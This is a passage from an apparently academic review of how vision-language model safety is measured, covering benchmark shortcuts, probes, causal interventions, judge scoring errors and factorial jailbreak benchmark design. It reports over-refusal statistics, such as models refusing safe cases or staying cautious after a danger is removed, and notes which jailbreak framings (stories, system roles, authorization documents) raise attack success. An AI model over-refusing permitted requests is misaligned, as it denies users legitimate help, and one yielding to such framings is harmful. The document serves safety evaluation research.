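A model can refuse most of the harmful requests discussed so far without using the image, because the request is harmful by itself. In situational risk, the image and the text are each harmless alone but dangerous in combination. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who uploads a photograph of a dish and asks for help with it.

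| | User asks for a description | User asks how to serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

A model has to use both the photograph and the request to get all four cells right. But it can solve a benchmark from the photograph alone if the benchmark contains only the right-hand column, or from the request alone if it contains only the bottom row. A unimodal shortcut is a rule that gets a benchmark's labels right from the photograph or the request alone. When a shortcut exists, a high score doesn't show that the model combined the image with the text.

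### Requests that give away the picture

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLSBench* that the text in most multimodal safety benchmarks already reveals what is harmful in the image. For example, a picture of online gambling comes with a question about setting up a gambling site. They used an image-capable version of Llama Guard to judge the image-text pairs in four older datasets, first with the image and then without it. In each dataset, the text alone was enough to judge at least 99% of the pairs.

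This check counts only the pairs that the judge flagged as unsafe, which were just 31% of the pairs in one dataset. If the judge misses harm that only the image shows, the check leaves those pairs out.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Hu and colleagues built VLSBench from 2,241 image-text pairs whose requests look harmless without the picture. They then fine-tuned models on safety examples with either text alone or both images and text. The safety rate below is the share of responses in which the model refuses or gives a warning.

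| Safety rate | LLaVA-1.5 (7B), FigStep questions | LLaVA-1.5 (7B), VLSBench | Qwen2-VL-7B, FigStep questions | Qwen2-VL-7B, VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.6% | 6.6% | 87.2% | 13.8% |
| Text-only training | 96.4% | 14.0% | 98.8% | 67.4% |
| Image-text training | 99.2% | 21.3% | 100% | 78.4% |

On FigStep's questions, text-only training works almost as well as training with images, as one would expect if the text reveals the harm. On VLSBench, it fell 7 and 11 points behind but still raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate by 54 points. The model may have become better at spotting risky combinations of image and text, or more cautious about everything. VLSBench can't distinguish these explanations because it excludes safe pairs.

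### Pictures that give away the label

Zhang and colleagues looked for the opposite problem in five public benchmarks of situational risk. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a classifier could separate safe from unsafe cases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

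Their simplest classifier used only coarse colour statistics from each image.

| Benchmark | Images | AUROC from pixel statistics |
|---|---|---|
| MMSafeAware | 445 | 1.000 |
| VLGuard | 999 | 0.989 |
| MOSSBench (type 2) | 76 | 0.895 |
| VSCBench | 1,751 | 0.593 |
| MSSBench | 578 | 0.586 |

A classifier can't determine from colour statistics whether food has spoiled. The safe and unsafe images in the first three benchmarks probably look different for reasons unrelated to danger, such as where the builders found them.

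VSCBench and MSSBench need a stronger classifier. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe, a linear classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They gave it only the vectors at the image positions. The image comes before the request in the input, and each position receives information only from earlier ones, so these vectors can't depend on the request. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.899 on images it hadn't seen.

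I would not give this result the same weight as the colour statistics. Every photograph in MSSBench keeps the same label whatever the request, so a probe that detects a visible hazard is doing part of the intended task. The result does show that a model can do well on these two benchmarks without using the request.

In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) independently audited six benchmarks and found a cruder shortcut in MSSBench's chat cases. Labelling a case unsafe whenever its image's longest side exceeds 640 pixels gives the correct answer for 82.3% of the 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. The safe images come from COCO, a standard photograph collection, and the unsafe ones come from the web. The colour statistics probably didn't reveal the size difference because Zhang and colleagues normalised them, which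 would discard image size.

The models don't seem to use the size cue. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same dimensions, the AUROC of the two open models that ranked the cases best fell by only 0.006 and 0.013. They also selected 88 pairs on which the size rule is no better than chance, and all seven commercial models scored within 6 points of their original accuracy. So a shortcut in a benchmark makes scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that a particular model used it.

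The two audits' seemingly conflicting results on VSCBench can both be true if the hazard is visible in the picture. Barrios and Barrios found no cue outside the scene, but they checked features of the image file and the request, such as dimensions and wording, whereas the probe used the content of the picture.

Reusing photographs creates another problem for anyone who trains a detector on such data. If researchers split MSSBench by request, 58.5% of the records have a photograph that appears in both the training and test sets. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B detected 88.0% of unsafe cases with that split, but 29.9% when the test set had new photographs.

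### Opposite requests for the same photograph

A benchmark can pair each photograph with both a harmless and a harmful request, so that the image alone does not predict the label. Zhang and colleagues did this with 198 photographs from MOSSBench, and an image-only probe scored exactly 0.5, as the pairing guarantees.

But the label can now be predicted from the request alone. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe that received the request with a plain grey image reached an AUROC of 0.9645, slightly above the 0.9390 it reached with the real photograph. On the 133 pairs that contained no words from an 80-word list of obvious hazard words, the text-only AUROC was still above 0.97, so sentence structure and other wording were enough to predict the label.

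HoliSafe, one of the benchmarks in the other audit, also uses the same image for both cases in a pair, and a model can again score well without seeing it. Barrios and Barrios found that one model reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the request alone, and that adding the image lowered the AUROC for seven of their 14 open models.

### Crossing scenes with requests

Zhang and colleagues removed both shortcuts by filling all four cells of the food table. They built 600 groups of four cases, each crossing a safe and a hazardous scene from MSSBench with an action request and an observation request. Only the action request with the hazardous scene is unsafe.

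A rule that uses only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups, counting each tie as half. An image-only rule must give both requests about the spoiled dish the same score, so the unsafe case can at best tie for first. A text-only rule must give the serving request the same score for both dishes, so the unsafe case can again at best tie.

The limit for AUROC over all groups is higher. Each unsafe case is compared with safe cases from the other three cells. For an image-only rule, the best possible results are:

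- spoiled food, description: 0.5, because the photographs are the same as in the unsafe cases
- fresh food, description: 1
- fresh food, serving: 1

The maximum is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6, or about 0.833. A text-only rule has the same maximum, but its 0.5 comes from the fresh food with the serving request. A model could therefore get a respectable-looking pooled AUROC of 0.83 on this test while ignoring either the image or the text.

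The table gives the share of groups in which each probe ranked the unsafe case first.

| Information available to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Text only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Image and text, processed separately | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Image and text, processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

The last row shows that the models' intermediate layers contain information about both the scene and the request, but not that the models combine them. For the row above it, Zhang and colleagues ran each model once with only the image and once with only the text, then joined the two vectors. The joined vectors contained most of the signal, even though the models never processed the image and text together in these runs.

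The danger is an interaction, because it exists only when the food is spoiled and the request is to serve it, but addition is enough to rank the unsafe case highest. If spoiled food scores one point and a request to serve food scores another, the unsafe case scores two and the other three score one, one and zero. A linear probe on two joined vectors computes this kind of sum.

The advantage from processing the inputs together is 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.1 for SmolVLM2-2.2B. The published rates are all consistent with a test set of 142 groups. If so, 2.8 points is a difference of four groups, which could easily be due to chance.

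A stricter test would make each request dangerous with a different picture. Suppose one photograph shows peanut brittle and the other wheat bread, and the user wants to serve the food to a guest with either a peanut allergy or coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Each food is dangerous for one guest and safe for the other. If a rule scores each combination by adding a score for the picture to a score for the request, the two dangerous combinations' scores add up to the same total as the two safe ones'. The rule therefore can't rank both dangerous combinations above both safe ones, and a probe that can must have access to more than separate signals for the picture and the request.

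Another weakness of the existing control is that the observation requests come from only eight templates, so a probe might recognise those templates instead of observation requests in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested new templates.

### Does the signal reach the answer?

A probe can find information that the model never uses in its response, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure responses. In the final layer, the share of groups in which the unsafe case ranked first fell to 0.831 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.556 for SmolVLM2-2.2B.

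Barrios and Barrios compared models' risk scores with their answers. They tested 14 open models of up to 10 billion parameters on 600 pairs of scenes from MSSBench, using the same request for both scenes in a pair. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene a higher risk score in 88.0% of pairs, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Part of this gap comes from a badly placed threshold. Choosing the best single threshold would raise the model's accuracy on individual scenes from 69.8% to 79.0%.

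Two models then received the requests from 150 pairs as an ordinary user would send them, without an instruction to assess safety. Qwen3.5-2B included a warning for 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B included one for about a quarter of each. In one case, the photograph placed the user on a railway track, and the user asked for camera settings to photograph moving trains. Both models discussed the settings without mentioning the track.

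The instruction to assess safety may have drawn the models' attention to the hazard, so the difference between scores and answers can't be attributed entirely to a failure to act on available information. But the ordinary answer is what matters to a user, and on these pairs it depended very little on whether the scene was dangerous.

### Severity grids and small edits

Larger benchmarks cover more kinds of combination, but with less control. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people rate 8,187 image-text pairs, grading the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful topic without harmful intent, such as a question about the mixtures in a chemistry textbook. Of the 27 possible patterns of ratings, 17 occurred.

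Models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When the image and text were each safe but the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly on their own. This fits the idea that models judge images and text separately better than they judge the two combined.

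VLSU, however, sorts its examples into a grid by label and is not a crossed experiment. No image appears twice, so the cells contain different pictures and different requests. The examples that are dangerous only when the image and text are combined may also be subtler in other ways. The human graders did well overall, with an F1 score of 91%, but that figure covers all the patterns together, so it doesn't show how hard people found these examples.

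*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) uses small edits to allow a closer comparison. Its benchmark, SSU-Bench, has 57 pairs that differ in one word of the request and 60 that differ in part of the image. In one example, the photograph shows a railing above a drop, and the user asks about standing either behind the railing or beyond it. Two annotators had to agree that each image and each request was harmless alone and that only one of the two combinations in each pair was unsafe.

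The three models tested did poorly on the image edits. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B each gave the right verdict on both versions for 25 of the 60 pairs, and InternVL3-8B did so for 15. Random verdicts would also get 15 pairs right on average.

SSU-Bench doesn't fully rule out unimodal shortcuts either. Within a word-edit pair, each wording has only one label, so a model might guess that "beyond" is riskier than "behind" without looking at the railing. Within an image-edit pair, each image has only one label, so a model might judge the image without reading the request. Crossing the edited requests with edited images would prevent both shortcuts, and testing the models with the image or text removed would show how much they rely on them.

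### Changing the evidence or asking the model about it

To find out what a model's decision depended on, researchers can change part of the input or the model's internal state and see whether the decision changes, or they can ask the model to name the source of the risk.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used the SSU-Bench pairs to intervene inside the models:

1. They ran the safe and unsafe versions of a pair and recorded the internal vectors at every layer.
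2. They ran the unsafe version again, but replaced the vectors at one layer and chosen positions with those from the safe run.
3. They measured how far the verdict moved towards the safe one, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

In the earlier layers, replacing the vectors for the edited part of the image changed the verdict substantially. In later layers it no longer did, but replacing the vector at the last input position did. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the average effect at the last position rose from 0.09 to 0.51 between two neighbouring layers, about two thirds of the way through the model.

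This is causal evidence that information from the edited region influenced the verdict. It applies only to pairs that the model had judged correctly, so it can't explain the many failures. A verdict can also be explained correctly and still be wrong. A linear readout from the image-edit pairs predicted the models' verdicts with an AUROC of at least 0.94 at the layer where the last position became effective, but its AUROC for the true labels levelled off between 0.75 and 0.82.

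In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) tried both approaches on 11 models, changing the input instead of the internal vectors. They started with 1,181 scenarios and made 2,452 variants by editing the text or image. Each model answered the original scenarios and the variants normally. For each original, it also filled in a structured report naming the source of the risk and the evidence for its decision.

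In 29.8% of cases, the normal answer was appropriate but the report was incomplete or wrong. Only 9.8% had both an appropriate answer and an adequate report. Li and Liu call the first group "heuristic successes", but the model may have used the right evidence and described it badly rather than used a shortcut. GPT-5.4 both wrote the reference evidence and judged the reports, so models may have lost marks for describing a scene differently from GPT-5.4.

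The reports don't reliably show what determines the answers, either. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision made the right decision in 51.1% of its reports but only 31.0% of its normal answers. LLaVA-OneVision did worse in its reports (15.2%) than in its normal answers (27.6%). Li and Liu acknowledge that a model may produce its explanation after it has already decided.

The edited scenarios show more clearly how models fail. When an edit removes the danger, a model should warn or refuse before the edit and help after it.

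| | Recognised the original danger | Then helped after the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 74.9% | 58.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 37.0% | 96.4% | 35.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 detected most dangers but often remained cautious after the dangers were gone, while Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision missed most of them. Asking the models to explain their behaviour would not have established this difference.

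Interventions are stronger evidence than self-reports about whether an input mattered, provided that the edit changes only what the researchers intended. Images are difficult to edit this precisely. In SSU-Bench, only 14 of the 60 image pairs are identical outside the marked region, because the editing software also changed other pixels. Even a precise edit may not show which aspect of the changed region the model reacted to, but self-reports can suggest an aspect to test next.

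### Why harmful cases need benign twins

A benign twin is a harmless case that differs from a harmful one in a single part. For example, a photograph of a spoiled dish with a request about serving it has two benign twins: the same request with a photograph of fresh food, and the same photograph with a request to describe it. A model that refuses the harmful case will also wrongly refuse the first twin if it ignores the picture, or the second if it ignores the request.

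Like MMJailBench, VLSBench has no benign cases, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. This can make the safety rate misleading. When Hu and colleagues removed the image from 200 VLSBench cases, Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, even though the model could no longer see the hazard. It refused more often, perhaps because the questions made less sense without the picture.

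In a group of four cases from the scene-action control, a model that always refuses gets three wrong. A stricter score gives credit only when the model handles both the harmful case and its harmless twin correctly, so a model that always refuses or never refuses scores zero.

Safe cases also change how we interpret a safety fix. Palaskar and colleagues measured refusals in two models under two instructions, one emphasising harmlessness and the other helpfulness. Their safe cases aren't matched twins, but they still reveal over-refusal.

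| Refusal rate | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmlessness | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, helpfulness | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmlessness | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, helpfulness | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

The unsafe column shows that both models refused more unsafe cases when the instruction emphasised harmlessness, but Gemini 1.5 also refused many more safe ones. Its gap in refusal between unsafe and safe cases is about 3 in log-odds under both instructions, so it became more cautious without getting much better at distinguishing them. Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused fewer safe cases, and its gap grew from 1.5 to 2.8.

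All seven commercial models that Barrios and Barrios tested on MSSBench labelled safe scenes correctly more often than unsafe ones, so over-refusal wasn't their main fault on that test. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, correctly labelled 96.5% of the safe scenes and 61.2% of the unsafe ones, so more caution would probably improve its results on MSSBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 over-refused in 29.6% of its EviSafe cases, and training it to refuse more often would make that worse.

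## Can the scoring itself create differences between conditions?

Scoring can create differences between conditions if the judge makes different mistakes in different conditions. The style of an answer often changes with the condition. For example, a request framed as fiction tends to produce a story, and one framed as code tends to produce code. If the judge is worse at recognising harm in stories, part of the measured effect of framing comes from the scoring.

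### How a judging error becomes an effect

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it scores as harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it scores as harmless. Together they determine the attack success rate that a study observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose attacks truly succeed 30% of the time under both an academic and a fictional framing, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Its specificity is 0.98 for academic answers but only 0.90 for stories, because it scores some lurid but useless stories as real help.

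- academic: 0.95 × 30% + 0.02 × 70% = 29.9%
- fiction: 0.95 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 35.5%

The study would report that fiction adds 5.6 points when it has no effect. Collecting more responses would only make the false result look more certain.

Errors that are the same in every condition do less damage. The formula then gives

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 in every condition, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 18.6. Such a judge shrinks differences and interactions measured in percentage points, but can't create them.

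A judge can create an interaction in log-odds even if its error rates are the same in every condition. In the earlier invented example of model C, fictional wording raises the success rate from 1% to 10% without a photograph and from 10% to 55% with one, which multiplies the odds by 11 both times. If the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 in every condition, the measured rates would rise from 5.9% to 14% without the photograph and from 14% to 54.5% with it. The odds would seem to grow 2.6-fold without the photograph and 7.4-fold with it, because false alarms distort the odds most when the true rate is close to zero.

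### Judges that react to style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' errors depend on style. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels agreed almost perfectly with the original ones, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses were harmful. Four open judge models then scored every version. The last column below shows the success rate that their error rates would produce if the true rate were 30%.

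| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original → story | Harmless responses flagged, original → story | Apparent effect of story style, in points (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | −12.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | −10.2 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | −7.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | +4.8 |

A factorial study that used one of the first three judges could find that fiction makes a model safer, while one that used Llama Guard 3 could find the opposite. Each error rate is based on only 50 responses, so Llama Guard 3's rise of six percentage points in false alarms is three responses and could be chance. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful responses when they were written as stories, which is much less likely to be chance. Bullet points changed each judge's accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

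*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked at a wider range of conditions, using 6,642 human labels of four open models' responses to five kinds of text-based attack. Judge accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. I think the paper's headline claim, that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, overstates how bad they are in general. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right.

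The labels show how unreliable a flag can be. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the two percentages).

False alarms distort results most when a study makes many attempts at each request and counts a success if any of them works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds this problem with an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request. Even ten attempts, the number Klerings and colleagues used in their grammar study, can be enough to cause it. With ten attempts and independent errors, a judge with a specificity of 0.98 would report success on 18% of requests to a model that never helps, and a judge with a specificity of 0.90 would report success on 65%.

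### Does high agreement with experts rule this out?

Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-5, the judge in MMJailBench, not to let disclaimers or fictional or academic framing affect the score when an answer contains harmful information. This should reduce the kind of error the HarmBench classifier made with stories, but it could also lead GPT-5 to overrate the harm in them.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5's scores with those of human experts. The overall attack success rates differed by 0.3 points, and the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.97. Kappa measures agreement between raters on an ordered scale. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on MMJailBench's five-point scale, confusing a 1 with a 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing a 3 with a 4. But an attack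 counts as successful if it scores 4 or higher, so confusing a 3 with a 4 is the easiest way to turn a failure into a success, and kappa gives such one-point disagreements the least weight.

A judge can have a high kappa and still create a large gap between conditions. Suppose, as an invented example, that under each of six framings, experts give 45% of responses a 1, 10% a 3, 10% a 4 and 35% a 5. The true success rate, counting scores of 4 and 5, is 45% in every framing. The judge agrees with the experts except that it raises every 3 to a 4 in stories and lowers every 4 to a 3 in code. It therefore reports 55% for stories and 35% for code, a 20-point gap that is absent from the experts' scores. Its overall success rate is still 45%, and its kappa is 0.995.

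The published agreement figures therefore can't validate the comparisons between conditions. Wang and colleagues don't break them down by framing, image condition or channel, and they don't say how many responses the experts labelled. The same applies to GPT-5's 96.3% accuracy on misread instructions. GPT-5 flagged misreadings 11 times as often for drawn instructions as for typed ones, so its accuracy could easily differ between the channels, which would bias the conditional success rate.

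Scoring errors probably don't explain the largest framing effects. On average, the story template succeeded 64% of the time and the system role 23%. If the true rate were 23% for both and GPT-5 scored the system role perfectly, it would have to count more than half of the harmless responses to the story template as successes to produce that gap. Those errors would put the overall success rate almost 7 points above the experts' figure, unless opposite errors under other framings cancelled them. Scoring errors could much more easily explain smaller gaps, such as the 3 points between the structured and academic templates or the 0.6-point lead of authorization documents.

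GPT-5 also judged its own answers. If it misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as harmless, it may both write such answers and score them as safe. This could distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between framings on one model. GPT-5 had the lowest success rate, 2.17%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8.96%. Ignoring false alarms, the true rates would be equal only if GPT-5 missed about three quarters of its own harmful answers and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some bias toward its own answers is plausible, but one that large seems unlikely.

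Wang and colleagues also provide a smaller judge that agrees closely with GPT-5 (kappa = 0.95). But they trained it on GPT-5's verdicts, so it has probably learned the same errors and isn't an independent check.

### Refusals and successes are different outcomes

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* argues that using GPT-4o as the judge throughout ViSafe-Eval keeps comparisons within a model fair, even if the absolute rates are inaccurate. This is true only if the judge makes the same errors in the conditions being compared, and the study reports no human check of whether it does.

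The study does show how much the choice of scoring method can matter. The researchers used keyword matching for some other parts of their work, though not for the refusal rates in the grid. When they switched off the safety neurons they had found with text, they measured the fall in refusals both ways on 200 new queries:

| Fall in refusals, in points | Keyword matching | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 |
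| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5 | 2.0 |

According to GPT-4o's verdicts, Gemma 4 31B mostly stopped using the stock phrases but still declined, so keyword matching made the intervention appear equally effective on both models. On the ViSafe-Eval queries, keyword matching and GPT-4o nearly agreed for Gemma, so a fixed correction for keyword matching would not work.

Attacks can fail without a refusal, so even a perfect judge of refusals would not measure attack success. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) separates these outcomes by having GPT-4o-mini first classify each response as a refusal, a failure to follow the request, or a successful attack, and then rate how specific and useful the help is. The table gives the results for four attack datasets.

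| | Refused | Did not follow the request | Helped | 100% minus refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20% | 76% | 4% | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 15% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39% | 1% | 59% | 61% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 42% | 1% | 57% | 58% |

A study that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would rank Llama 3.2 Vision as the least safe of the four models, although that model gave harmful help least often.

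The boundary between the first two categories is also debatable. Ren and colleagues explain that Llama 3.2 Vision often mistook a prompt for a request to identify someone and gave a generic refusal. They instruct the judge to choose "did not follow" when several categories apply. Another researcher could reasonably count many of these responses as refusals, which would raise the refusal rate well above 20% without changing the success rate.

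Partial help causes a similar problem. On FigStep's questions, LLaVA-1.5 complied fully 48% of the time and partially another 30%, so its success rate is 48% or 78% depending on whether partial help counts. MMJailBench counts partial information as a failure, whereas the human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful. A framing that turned refusals into partial answers would raise the success rate under the labellers' rule but not under MMJailBench's.

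*OmniSafeBench-MM*, which compares many published attacks, scores each response from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 for fit with the request and for level of detail. An attack counts as successful only if the response scores at least 3 on all three scales. The separate scores can show differences that are not visible in the success rate. FigStep succeeded on 4.2% of requests to both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the average detail score was 3.70 for GPT-5 and 1.50 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 probably gave longer safe answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave brief refusals.

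A low detail score is harder to interpret when the answer is harmful, because the model may be withholding detail or may lack the information to give more. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity. It also reports no comparison of its scores with human labels, so each of the three scores may contain errors of unknown size.

### What a factorial study should report

A factorial study should report how well its judge agrees with human labellers within each level of each factor. The labellers should see the plain request and the response, without the framing, so that the condition can influence them only through the response. They also need to label some responses that the judge passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged responses, so it could estimate how many flags were correct but not how many harmful responses the judge had missed.

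With labels of both kinds, researchers can reverse the earlier formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with two framings, this turns both 29.9% and 35.5% back into 30%. But sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and the interval has to include their uncertainty. Suppose each framing has 2,720 responses, as for one model in MMJailBench, and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per framing. If all responses are independent, the results are:

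- uncorrected difference: 5.6 points, with a 95% margin of 2.5
- corrected difference: 0 points, with a 95% margin of 6.3

The uncorrected result is wrong, even though it looks conclusive. The corrected result is much less precise, mainly because there are so few labels. Ten times as many model responses would reduce its margin of error only to 5.7 points, whereas ten times as many labels would reduce it to 3.3.

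*A Coin Flip for Safety* instead multiplies the observed success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but leaves out the harmful responses the judge missed. Precision also depends on the true rate of harmful responses, so researchers have to measure it separately in each condition. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 has a precision of 95% when 30% of responses are harmful, but 49% when 2% are.

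A second judge, preferably from a different developer, is a cheaper check. Researchers should recalculate each contrast with it, because two judges can agree on most responses and still disagree about the effect of a framing. They can also reword the first judge's instructions. When Zhang reworded a judge's instructions in 12 ways, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate varied from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the spread exceeded 13 points for four of the six models. If a contrast changes sign under another judge or wording, only human labels can show which result is right.

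## What does control cost in coverage and realism?

Adding a plain framing, control images and benign twins would make MMJailBench's results easier to interpret, but each addition multiplies the size of a crossed grid. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Design | Calculation | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| Published grid | 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 | 16,320 |
| Plain framing | 272 × 7 × 5 × 2 | 19,040 |
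| Four control images | 272 × 7 × 9 × 2 | 34,272 |
| A benign twin for every intent | 272 × 7 × 9 × 2 × 2 | 68,544 |
| Ten languages | 272 × 7 × 9 × 2 × 2 × 10 | 685,440 |

The plain framing adds relatively few combinations to test because it is only a seventh level of an existing factor, while the twins are a new factor and double the number of combinations. With the twins, 16 models would have to give about 1.1 million responses in each language, compared with the 261,120 that Wang and colleagues collected, and a judge would have to score every one. Using three templates per framing would triple that total.

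Control also takes people's time. *Lingua-SafetyBench* contains 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages, drawn from 145,440 candidates. At least two people reviewed each candidate. They discarded 45,000 and corrected 18,563 of the pairs they kept.

### Running only some of the cells

Researchers can often answer a question without running every cell, but what they give up depends on how they choose the cells.

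A fractional factorial design runs a fixed, balanced part of the grid. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that attack success is 10% unless fictional wording and a photograph occur together, when it is 40%. The channel has no effect. A full grid with two framings, two photograph conditions and two channels has eight cells, and a researcher runs these four:

| Framing | Photograph | Channel | Attack success |
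|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Present | Drawn | 40% |
| Fiction | Absent | Typed | 10% |
| Plain | Present | Typed | 10% |
| Plain | Absent | Drawn | 10% |

Drawn instructions average 25% and typed ones 10%, so drawing seems to add 15 points. But in these four cells, the instruction is drawn exactly when fiction and the photograph are both present or both absent, so comparing the channels also measures the interaction between the fictional framing and the photograph. Statisticians call such effects aliased, and collecting more responses to the same four cells cannot separate them. The other four cells would show a channel effect of −15 points, and averaging the two halves would give the correct effect of zero.

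Fractional designs work well when interactions are small. That assumption is risky here because, in FigStep's ablation, the effect of rendering an instruction as an image changed sign depending on the wording.

A pairwise covering array, a tool from software testing, is a set of cells in which every pair of levels from any two factors appears at least once. MMJailBench has 60 contextual cells, each a combination of framing, picture and channel. A covering array needs at least 30 of them, because there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of framing and picture. Thirty are enough if the two channels are assigned so that every framing and every picture appears with both.

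The reduction is larger for the extended grid. With seven framings, nine image conditions, two channels and a harmful or benign request, the grid has 252 cells, and a covering array uses only 63 of them. That makes 272 × 63 = 17,136 cases per model, barely more than the published grid.

A covering array is good at finding combinations that fail but poor at explaining why they fail. If each framing meets each picture in only one channel, a high success rate could come from the framing and picture together or from those two combined with the channel. The 63-cell array would also give most harmful requests a different context from their benign twins, so a difference in results between twins could come from the context rather than the harmfulness of the request.

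Random assignment avoids this systematic aliasing. Each intent gets its own random selection of cells, and its benign twin gets the same cells. Across many intents, every combination of levels appears, so researchers can estimate any interaction for which they have enough responses. Conjoint researchers similarly draw each profile at random from a distribution they fix in advance, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* describes.

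It also lets researchers cover more intents with the same number of responses. If two responses to the same intent have a correlation of 0.3 (the invented value used before), 16,320 responses from 272 intents carry about as much information about the overall rate as 870 independent ones. Testing ten random cells for each of 1,632 intents also produces 16,320 responses, but these carry about as much information as 4,400 independent ones. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error falls from 3.3 percentage points to 1.5.

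But random assignment requires writing 1,632 distinct harmful intents. It also makes comparisons between conditions noisier, because each condition gets a somewhat different set of intents and differences in their difficulty no longer cancel exactly. And a developer can't look up all the contexts in which a model fails on a particular intent, since each intent appears in only ten of the 60. Random assignment is still usually the best of the three designs for estimating the effects of factors.

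### MMJailBench's 1,500-case version

Wang and colleagues also provide a smaller version with 1,500 cases, 9% of the full grid. They sampled the cases to roughly preserve the original proportions of harm domains, framings, pictures and channels.

The small version reproduces overall scores well. Its attack success rate differs from the full version's by −0.06 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to 0.30. The average absolute difference is 0.79 points, and the largest is 3.53.

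These figures come from 32 "cells", which Wang and colleagues don't define. They could be 16 models with two channels each, but that is a guess. They can't be contextual cells, because each of those has only 25 cases in the small version. A single response would move a cell's rate by 4 points, so an average difference of 0.79 would be practically impossible.

The table shows how precise the small version is for one model. It assumes independent responses and success rates near 50%.

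| Quantity | Cases behind each rate | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 1,500 | ±2.5 |
| Difference between the two channels | 750 | ±5.1 |
| Difference between two pictures | 300 | ±8.0 |
| Difference between two framings | 250 | ±8.8 |
| Rate in one contextual cell | 25 | ±19.6 |
| Interaction of two framings with channel, averaged over pictures | 125 | ±17.5 |
| The same interaction for one picture | 25 | ±39.2 |

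This is precise enough to check whether a new version of a model has become much less safe and to find large framing effects, but not to compare the five picture conditions, which differ by less than the margin on most of the 16 models. Only very large interactions would show up, such as the 64-point swing in FigStep's ablation.

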